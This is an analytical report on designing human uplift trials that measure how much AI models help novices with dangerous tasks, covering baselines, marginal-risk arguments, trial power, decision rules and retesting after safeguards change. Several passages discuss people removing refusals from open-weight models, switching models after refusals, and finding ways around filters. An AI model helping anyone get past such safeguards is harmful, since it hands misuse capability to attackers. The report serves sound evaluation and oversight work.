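Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 20%, 30% and 40% succeed with three successive models from one developer. The developer's policy requires stronger protections for any model that adds more than 15 percentage points to the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Uplift over the internet alone | Uplift over the previous option | Ratio to the previous option |
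|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10 points | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Second | 30% | 20 points | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Third | 40% | 30 points | 10 points | 1.3 |

Each step adds 10 points, so a developer that compares each model with the one before never reaches its 15-point limit, even though total uplift is 30 points by the third model. A limit on the ratio would work even worse, because the ratio falls with every release. The developer could also make the steps smaller by releasing models more often.

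*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether people in the baseline have AI. Depending on which baseline is used, the third model either crosses the 15-point limit or stays well below it.

A comparison with the previous model also needs a much larger trial. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 32 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 40%, but about 356 per group for the difference between 30% and 40%. Most of the biological trials described earlier had fewer than 80 per group. Even with 100 per group, only about one trial in three would find a significant difference between the second and third models, and a developer could easily mistake a series of inconclusive results for evidence that each new model added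 no uplift.

If the baseline is the best model available, uplift can change even if the developer does nothing. Suppose 40% of participants succeed with the third model, and just before its release a rival releases a model that 35% succeed with. The third model then adds 5 points. If a month later another rival releases a model that 45% succeed with, the figure becomes −5. It rises again if the rivals withdraw their models or tighten their safeguards. The third model's uplift over the internet alone stays at 30 points throughout.

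The internet is a steadier baseline, but it changes too. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so a control group with "the internet alone" gets some help from AI unless the researchers block those answers.

### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection, an AI company, used a rival model as the baseline when it assessed Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes a trial with 20 participants who had no scientific or technical education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at its highest reasoning setting. Participants knew the models only by aliases.

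Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with no help except their assigned model. An expert graded the plans on 14 weighted criteria, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages. Reflection excluded one further participant who did not finish.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
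| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |
| Mean without the highest score | 0 | About 1.1 |

One person accounts for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined score. Reflection says the difference is not statistically significant and describes the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. It concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

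That conclusion goes further than the design allows. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't measure the uplift from either model. If both models had raised scores equally, the difference between the groups would still have been about zero. The medians suggest that a typical novice scores zero on this task after five hours with either model, but a task on which 17 of 20 people score zero is too hard to reveal moderate help. The trial is also too small to rule out help for a minority of users. One of ten Beam users scored above zero, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

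The most worrying result is that someone without scientific training scored 56 on what appears to be a 100-point scale. This outlier matters more than Reflection's conclusion implies, because a single success could be disastrous with this kind of threat. The score may have been a fluke, or that person may have known more than the others. Only a control group could show how often novices do that well without AI.

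Refusals may explain part of the gap. Beam and Kimi K3 scored 61% and 60% on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, but Beam refuses far more high-risk biology requests. If its refusals held people back in the trial, the advantage would disappear for anyone who removes them, as users of open-weight models can.

A comparison with a rival can still show whether a new model is clearly better than what people already have. Reflection chose a strong rival, since Kimi K3 did best of 13 models on three of the biology tests. That makes the comparison realistic, but a large increase is less likely than it would be against an average model.

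### If everyone points to everyone else

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". Under its safety framework, this means the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand the threats people face relative to comparable open-weight models. This is an argument about marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* defines as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach.

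There is a good case for this view. If an equally capable model is free to download and refuses less, withholding Beam would take almost nothing away from an attacker but would deprive other people of benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that open weights let groups with little money study and build on existing systems, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

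The same report says that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites this judgement but leaves out the condition about dangerous capability. The omission matters because the framework concerns the most capable open-weight models. Z.AI, which develops such models, employs some of the people who wrote the framework.

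The main objection to marginal risk is that every developer can cite the others' models. Suppose two companies each offer a model that gives 30 points of uplift over the internet alone. If either company withdraws its model, people switch to the other and still gain 30 points, but if both withdraw, people gain nothing. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, although the two together add 30 points.

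The argument can apply even before either model is public. If each company expects the other to release, each can say that its own release will make no difference. Both then release, and each company's prediction comes true because the other acted on the same reasoning.

A second model of equal ability may also help, because people can consult both. If each model answers 60% of difficult questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, at least one will be right on 84% of those questions. A user who can tell which answer is right, or who can test both, gains from having the second model.

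Timing is also a problem for open-weight models because developers can't withdraw them. A company might release open weights because a rival's closed model already offers the same help. If the rival tightens its safeguards a month later, the open model becomes the easiest source of that help and stays available. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious triggers in pre-release tests of open-weight models.

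Marginal risk is also hard to measure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that comparisons require a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Uplift over the best available model measures what a company would achieve by withholding its own model. Governments, and groups of companies that can act together, need total uplift instead, because they can affect the whole 30 points. Total uplift also determines how much a country should spend on defences such as vaccines and disease surveillance.

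### Where blocked users go

Safeguards can send people to another company's model. The earlier formula for deployed uplift used a model that gives 30 points without safeguards and 5 points when they work. If they fail to stop 20% of users, average uplift is 10 points. Now suppose that half of the people they stop switch to a rival model that gives 25 points:

0.2 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 18 points

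The developer's figure of 10 points is still correct for its own system. But the safeguards have lowered the uplift these people get from all models by only 12 points, from 30 to 18, instead of by 20. The rival's model also becomes more dangerous in practice because more people with bad intentions now use it, even though a new trial of that model would give the same result.

None of the trials discussed here measured how many people switch models. The closest evidence is the variation in refusal rates among models that anyone can download. The Beam report includes a test with 398 high-risk biology requests that models should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, and the other ten models each refused at most 35.9%. A person refused by one model can therefore often find another that answers, though switching takes effort and the replacement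 may be less capable.

People who keep using one model change what they ask it to do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models write emails. Both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. Everyone starts with a routine request, and an excellent draft encourages them to try something difficult next. The better model writes more excellent drafts, so a larger share of its second requests are difficult. Over the two rounds, its average success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the worse model.

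A trial in which everyone attempts the same task avoids this reversal, but it doesn't count people who attempt something only because a better model encourages them. Suppose 10 people attempt an attack with a model that gives each a 30% chance of success, so 3 successes are expected. If a new model raises the chance to 40% and attracts 20 more people, 12 successes are expected. The trial would correctly find 10 more percentage points of uplift, but expected harm would quadruple.

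Li explains that old habits can also hide an improvement, because users may have learned from an earlier model not to ask for things the new one can do. A trial soon after release would then underestimate uplift, and the error would shrink as users discovered the new abilities.

### Control groups that already know AI

People generally get better at using AI with practice, so an old uplift estimate tends to become too low even if the model never changes. Researchers can't assume that new recruits have no experience with AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that most participants in such trials will be college students who already know AI systems, and says that even a change to the user interface could increase or reduce uplift.

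METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that people with more experience using AI tools reported larger gains from them. This fits with users becoming more skilled through practice, although people who benefit more from AI also have more reason to keep using it. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These estimates combine the effects of better models and more skilled users, and METR warns that people are poor judges of such gains.

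Experience with AI also affects the control group. If some members secretly use a chatbot, the trial underestimates uplift. Suppose true uplift is 30 points and a fifth of the control group uses the same model as the treatment group, with the same benefit. The measured difference will average 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. If half the control group uses the model, the difference will average 15 points.

Habit could have the opposite effect, because people who rely on AI every day may do worse without it than people who never had it. If the control group's success rate falls from 10% to 6% as a result, measured uplift rises by 4 points even though the model gives no more help than before. That increase would reflect a real effect of losing access, but it would be weak evidence of how much AI adds to the abilities of someone who has never relied on it.

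### The developers who would not work without AI

The best evidence on how these changes can spoil a trial comes from software development, where METR ran two similar productivity trials less than a year apart. Such trials matter for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner, and developers' policies treat a large enough acceleration as a capability threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

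In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. eWeek's *Surprise* describes how METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and recorded how long it took. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

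METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates of how AI changed the time per task:

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
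| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first and second rows suggest that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up in less than a year. However, six of the original developers did not take part again, and those who returned may have differed from those who didn't. Both of the later intervals also include zero.

METR considers the new data unreliable for estimating the size of the effect, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Another developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

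Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured average saving falls to 22.5%.

Now suppose a better model cuts the time on those 40 tasks by 80%, and the developer withholds 36 of them. The better model raises the true saving to 38% but lowers the trial's estimate to about 14%. Random assignment can't prevent this error, since the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

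For this reason, METR thinks its newer estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. This seems right for time, although other problems make the size of the error hard to judge. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from doing tasks without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so their recorded times are unreliable.

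The result may overstate the value of the extra work, because people with AI take on tasks that weren't worth doing before and can save a lot of time on work that matters little. In METR's survey, the median reported gain was 3 times in speed but between 1.4 and 2 times in value, depending on the question.

### A company compared with its own past

Trials without AI are becoming harder to run, so researchers studying the acceleration of AI research also use other evidence, such as staff surveys. Surveys are easy to do but give weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers. In later informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up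 to 12 times faster.

Another option is to compare a company's progress with its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

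The baseline here is Anthropic's own past, with no control group. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimated acceleration. If the earlier pace was only 80% of normal, the true acceleration is about 1.5 times. But the comparison understates AI's total contribution, because it leaves out whatever help Anthropic's researchers were already getting from AI in the earlier period.

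The choice of baseline will come up again with each new report. If next year's report uses the pace of 2026 as its baseline, continued progress at nearly twice the old rate will count as no acceleration.

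## How should trials be designed when a response is expected?

A trial that compares the internet with one released model produces a single uplift estimate. If that estimate changes from one year to the next, the cause could be a stronger model, better filters, more practised users or a better search engine. Researchers who expect the developer to respond can separate some of these causes by adding groups that differ in only one respect.

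### Four groups in one trial

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 400 novices to four groups of 100 and give everyone the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

| Group | What participants can use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Websites and a search engine, with no AI | 10% |
| Anchor | The internet and an older, frozen model without safeguards | 25% |
| Unprotected | The internet and the new model without safeguards | 40% |
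| Released | The internet and the new model with its safeguards | 18% |

The anchor model is there so that researchers can use it again in later trials and compare results from different dates. Subtracting one success rate from another gives three estimates:

- **Capability growth** is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Neither model has safeguards, so the gap reflects the models themselves.
- **The effect of the safeguards** is 18 − 40 = −22 points. The underlying model is the same in both groups.
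- **Deployed uplift** is 18 − 10 = 8 points.

The anchor model's own uplift is 25 − 10 = 15 points, and 15 + 15 − 22 gives the overall 8 points. With only the internet and released groups, researchers would still have found the 8 points, but they could not have told whether the model was weak or was strong with effective filters. This matters if someone steals the model, because its uplift without filters is 30 points.

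The design also shows that comparing the released group with the anchor group can be misleading. The released group did 7 points worse, so a developer could truthfully announce that its new product helps novices less than an old model did. But the old model had no safeguards in this trial, and the new one is much more capable.

The 8-point estimate applies to people who try about as hard as the volunteers did. Under the earlier formula for deployed uplift, it could be close to 30 points for people who persist until they get past the filters.

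Researchers can't run the released group until the safeguards exist. If the developer has not yet responded, researchers can run the other three groups first, then repeat the trial with new participants in all four. The retest should include the original unprotected model, because a second result for it helps show how much of any fall in the uplift estimate is due to chance in the first trial.

If the developer has both retrained the model and added filters, a fifth group can use the retrained model without the filters. If 33% of that group succeed, retraining accounts for 7 of the 22 points and the filters for the other 15. Amazon could have separated the effects of the two parts of its response this way in its retest.

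### Why the groups have to run together

Reusing the internet and anchor results from an earlier trial saves money, but it can inflate the estimates of capability growth and deployed uplift. Suppose the earlier trial ran a year ago, when people had less practice with AI and search engines were worse, and that 6% of the internet group and 18% of the anchor group succeeded. Comparing the new groups with those old results gives a capability growth of 22 points instead of 15, and a deployed uplift of 12 points instead of 8. The estimated effect of the safeguards is still −22 points, because it compares two groups that were tested at the same time.

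Medical researchers have the same problem in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) describes these trials as open-ended, with new treatments joining and others leaving under rules that the researchers set in advance. Sharing a control group also reduces the number of participants needed. Testing three models with 100 people per group takes 600 people in separate trials, but 400 in one trial with a shared control group.

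When a treatment joins a trial late, some of the control patients, called non-concurrent controls, will have enrolled before it was available. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, warn that using these patients can bias the estimate if results are drifting over time. A change in standard care, a different mix of patients or a pandemic can cause such drift, for example, according to *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* points out that non-concurrent controls could add more statistical power the later a treatment joins, so the temptation to use them is strongest for late arrivals.

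Statisticians can try to adjust for the drift, but a simple adjustment works only if the drift affects every group alike. That is unlikely in an uplift trial, because practice with chatbots helps the groups given a chatbot, while AI-written search results mainly help the internet group. Randomly assigning participants to groups that run at the same time avoids the need for an adjustment.

The anchor group can also reveal drift. In the example, its success rate rose from 18% to 25% although the model had not changed. With 100 people per group, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance. If it was not, something about the people, the internet or the trial itself must have changed.

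An anchor is useful only if it stays available and unchanged, and developers regularly retire old models. An open-weight model is a good choice because researchers can keep their own copy. When an anchor becomes too weak to be informative, they can run the old and new anchors together in one trial before dropping the old one. Each replacement adds error. In the four-group trial, the 95% interval for capability growth is 15 ± 13 points. Adding up the growth from four separate trials of that size gives an interval of about ±26 points, whereas comparing the latest model directly with the original anchor would give about ±13.

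### A hundred people per group

*Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, *n*, to detect a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 10% against 25%:

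n = [1.96√(2 × 0.175 × 0.825) + 0.842√(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75)]² / 0.15² ≈ 100

The other comparisons need different numbers. The last column uses the stricter 0.5% level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI.

| Comparison | Success rates | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
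|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and anchor | 10% and 25% | 100 | 170 |
| Anchor and unprotected | 25% and 40% | 152 | 259 |
| Unprotected and released | 40% and 18% | 66 | 112 |
| Internet and released | 10% and 18% | 295 | 500 |

Deployed uplift is the hardest of these to detect because good safeguards make it small. With 100 people per group, its 95% interval is 8 ± 9.6 points, which includes zero. Researchers could put 295 people in each of the internet and released groups and 152 in each of the other two, for a total of 894, almost six times as many as in the Active Site trial.

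Most published trials are far smaller. By the same formula, a trial with 77 people per group, about the size of Active Site's, would reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 28%. A trial with 10 per group, like several of Anthropic's and Reflection's trial of Beam, would reliably detect only a rise from 10% to roughly 68% or more. The formula is only approximate for such small groups, but a finding of no significant difference from a trial of that size provides almost no evidence about whether there is moderate uplift.

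Graded scores carry more information than a count of successes, so trials that use them need fewer people. A trial with ten people per group can reliably detect a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations. In Anthropic's planning trial, people using Opus 4 scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, that difference is almost three standard deviations. A small trial was therefore enough to show that the model helped, though not by how much.

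The stricter 0.5% significance level makes sense for a young field in which false discoveries could set bad precedents. It is a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe, because a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. With 100 people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25% at the 5% level, but about a 49% chance at the 0.5% level.

Some researchers doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with five people per group. Three people with AI and one without it completed the task on their first attempt, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper argues that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for formal tests, and that researchers should focus on describing how AI helps or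 hinders. For example, while preparing the pilot, the researchers noticed that an earlier version of the chatbot often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

Observations like this help predict when an estimate will go out of date, because a developer may well fix such an error in the next version. They can't replace the estimate, though, because a developer deciding whether 8 points of uplift is tolerable needs to know that it is not 25. Following the pilot's recommendation to divide the task into independent segments is useful in trials of any size, since people who fail one stage can still attempt the next. Researchers can then measure how well everyone does at the later stages, instead of only the few who would otherwise get that far.

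### A rule written before the result

A developer that sees the result before setting a limit can choose the limit to suit the result. To prevent this, the developer can publish, before the trial, a decision rule that specifies the outcome, the comparison and the action that will follow.

Gupta and colleagues wrote their rule for Amazon's trial in advance. Their threshold exceedance framework, published in July 2026, also specifies who counts as a non-expert and which parts of an attack the plans must cover. It sets a minimum and maximum level of training for most participants, so another developer could recruit a comparable group.

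The choice of rule made a large difference to the outcome. Experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of a teacher with a doctorate. In each of the four domains, between 19% and 69% of the instructions met this standard, above the preset limit of 10%. A rule based on the quality of the instructions alone would therefore have called for action in all four domains, although the model materially improved people's plans only in the radiological domain.

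Amazon's rule for material uplift was also demanding, because both new and revised plans had to meet it. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model that helped people greatly with new plans but little with revisions would not meet the criterion. Requiring both is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but a cautious developer would act if either comparison gave a worrying result.

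How a rule treats uncertainty also affects the developer's incentives. Suppose a company promises to act only if deployed uplift is significantly above zero. In the invented trial, with 100 people per group, it would do nothing. A smaller trial would make the company even less likely to have to act.

Now suppose the company promises to release the model only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 15 points. With 100 people per group, the upper end is about 17.6, so it can't release the model. With 295 people per group and the same success rates, the upper end falls to about 13.6, so it can. This rule gives the company a reason to pay for a larger trial. It also makes the company less likely to loosen its safeguards after a result that is low by chance, which is one way noisy estimates can destabilise the feedback between trials and responses.

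The rule must also specify when researchers will check the results. If they check five times during a trial and stop as soon as one check is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Platform trials use stricter significance thresholds for interim checks to reduce this risk.

### Freezing the model and sealing the task

Researchers can keep the treatment constant by using a frozen version of the model. The hidden instructions, tools and filters around it must also be frozen, since a change to any of them can alter the help people get. Several experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. For models too sensitive to share openly, the developer could provide access through a secure research environment.

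The released group is a special case because its product keeps changing. Researchers can give this group a frozen copy, which gives a clean estimate of the system's uplift on one date, or ordinary accounts, which give an estimate of the uplift from what the public had during the trial. Ordinary accounts also make it harder for a developer to treat participants differently from other customers. Either choice is reasonable if the researchers report it and record any updates.

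Even if researchers freeze the model, the developer can still train its successor on the task. Researchers can guard against this by writing several versions of the task, checking in a pilot that they are about equally difficult, and keeping some sealed for the retest. If the developer's safeguards lower success from 40% to 18% on the original task but only from 40% to 31% on a sealed one, most of the reduction is specific to the task the developer knew about.

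Showing that the two reductions differ would take about 390 people in each of four groups, because the difference between two differences is hard to estimate precisely. Running the whole retest on a sealed task is cheaper. The result may be less precise than one would like, but the developer will not have trained the model on that task.

A sealed task may be usable in only one trial. When participants use a closed model, their questions pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could reconstruct the task from them even if the researchers publish nothing. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study the conversations, but outsiders may not be able to check that it complies. If the model is open-weight, the researchers can avoid this problem by running it on their own machines.

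This conflicts with another proposal from Paskov and colleagues' interviews, a shared library of standard tasks. A library would spread the work of writing good tasks and make trials easier to compare, but the more often researchers use a task, the more likely developers are to learn it. Researchers could share each task's specification and scoring method while keeping the particular versions sealed.

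Someone other than the developer should hold the sealed tasks. An independent evaluator could also randomize the participants, appoint the graders and apply the decision rule. This protects against a developer that chooses convenient participants or publishes only reassuring results. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a contract can secure the right to publish, though researchers' bargaining power may depend on how much they rely on the developer for access.

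Independent analysis matters even if everyone is honest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a study in which other researchers reanalysed social and behavioural science data. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time. Agreement that a model helps somewhat is not enough when its release depends on whether uplift is 13 points or 16.

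### When an estimate expires

An uplift estimate can go out of date overnight or last for years, depending on what the developer does, so it is better to give both an expiry date and the events that would invalidate it. In the four-group trial, different events affect different estimates.

| Estimate | Events that should end its use |
|---|---|
| Anchor model's uplift, 15 points | The internet group gains much better tools, or people become much better at using AI |
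| New model's unprotected uplift, 30 points | The developer retrains the model, or someone builds a tool that makes it much easier to use for the task |
| Effect of the safeguards, −22 points | The developer changes the filters or the access rules, or someone publishes a way around them |
| Deployed uplift, 8 points | Any of the above |

A developer can watch for some of these events with little effort. For instance, it could commit to running a new trial if new tools raise the model's score on a set of troubleshooting questions by 10 points. The score is too weak a proxy for uplift to provide the new estimate, but a rise can show that the old estimate is no longer safe to use.

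The closest precedent comes from medical devices. An AI system that reads scans may need frequent updates, and repeating the full approval process for each would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024). The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025.

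A similar plan for an AI model might let the developer tighten its filters without a new trial. The developer would have to repeat the comparison between the internet and released groups if it narrowed a filter, and repeat the trial with all four groups if it retrained the model. Such a plan would cover changes like the narrowing of Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers.

The comparison with medical devices is limited because the FDA can keep a device off the market, while an AI developer that writes its own plan can also rewrite it. Also, a device manufacturer tests whether an update still works for cooperative doctors and patients, but an AI developer has to consider people who will search for whatever the update has made easier as well.

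### Trials every six months

The most obvious objection is that trials are too slow. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, while the laboratory phase of the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks.

Luca Righetti, the METR researcher who helped lead that trial, accepts that running one for every release isn't feasible. In February 2026 he proposed a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year at first, to check the benchmarks that developers would keep using for each model.

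Righetti says his argument holds only if developers can reverse their releases. If a trial shows too much uplift from a closed model, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, or when even a few months of exposure would be too dangerous.

Even with two trials a year, there could be a long gap between a model's release and its first result. Active Site's results came out about six months after its laboratory work ended. If a company releases a model just after one trial begins, the next trial starts six months later. With two months for that trial and six for the analysis, the first result arrives 14 months after the release. If the researchers prepare the analysis in advance and finish it in a month, the wait falls to nine months. Faster analysis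 would help almost as much as running the trials continuously, which Righetti suggests for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence.

Righetti thinks skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, an estimated $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model at little cost, but models often outperform experts on it within months, after which the benchmark can no longer rule out danger. Companies could share the cost of trials, or government institutes could run them.

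He also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so it is easy to add another model once the participants are there. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use all the models, as in the Active Site trial, but estimating the extra model's effect separately requires another group of participants. At Active Site's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with four groups of 100 would cost about $5 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because of the fixed costs, but two such trials a year would still be a serious expense for a research group, though a minor one for the largest AI companies.

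Reusing data from earlier trials can save time in medicine, but it works poorly for uplift trials. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, which reuses data from patients in an earlier trial when the new model's output agrees with the old one's. If both models would have flagged the same patient, the doctor would probably have acted the same way, so the earlier outcome can be reused. Two chatbots hardly ever give the same answers throughout a long conversation, so few participants in an uplift trial would qualify.

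Gradual releases are another source of quick evidence. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. If the order doesn't depend on customers' skill or motivation, researchers can compare those who already have it with those still waiting. This could work well for measuring effects on productivity, but it is much less useful for weapons, because so few people attempt anything dangerous that the comparison would almost never include an attempt.

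Slow trials also make preparation more important. Righetti argues that companies should build and test their safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters can take months to develop. They should also decide beforehand which results would require those safeguards. A company that starts work only after an alarming result may have to choose between delaying its product and relying on filters it has barely tested.

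### What to publish and what to withhold

Even a well-designed trial can be useless to outsiders if the developer reports it badly. The reporting standard STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, all of which a report must meet to count as detailed enough for independent scrutiny. Several are well suited to results that developers will act on. Under these, a developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it recorded this in advance, predict how the model's performance will change soon after release, and disclose how long its staff had to consider the results.

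STREAM scores only benchmarks, but an appendix offers preliminary guidance for human trials and refers researchers to standards from medicine and economics. The guidance is to report details that the published trials often omit, such as how much training in AI participants received and how the researchers dealt with cheating. STREAM also suggests giving the control group the same training, in case it teaches something useful about the task itself.

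*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) fills much of this gap with 33 guidelines for the trials themselves, including registering the plan publicly, choosing one main outcome beforehand and measuring participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups. It also distinguishes four levels of openness, each supporting stronger claims than the last: researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have an outsider verify them, or have others repeat the analysis or the whole study.

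Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves trials, as the paper acknowledges. The guidelines cover how to report a study well more than what happens afterward. Under them, researchers should state when others should not extrapolate from a result. This is close to an expiry condition, but a developer could follow that advice and still never retest a model after changing it.

Publishing a weapons trial in full is risky because an attacker could learn which steps are hard and which model helps with them, and because published tasks can end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, so it needs enough time and expertise to examine the evidence.

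Most of the information outsiders need to check an estimate is not dangerous to publish. In the four-group trial, the developer could publish the number of people in each group, their success rates, the model versions, the dates, the decision rule and the expiry conditions without describing the task. Anyone could then recalculate the 15, −22 and 8 points and check whether the developer followed its decision rule. Only the independent body would need to judge whether the task was a good stand-in for the real threat.
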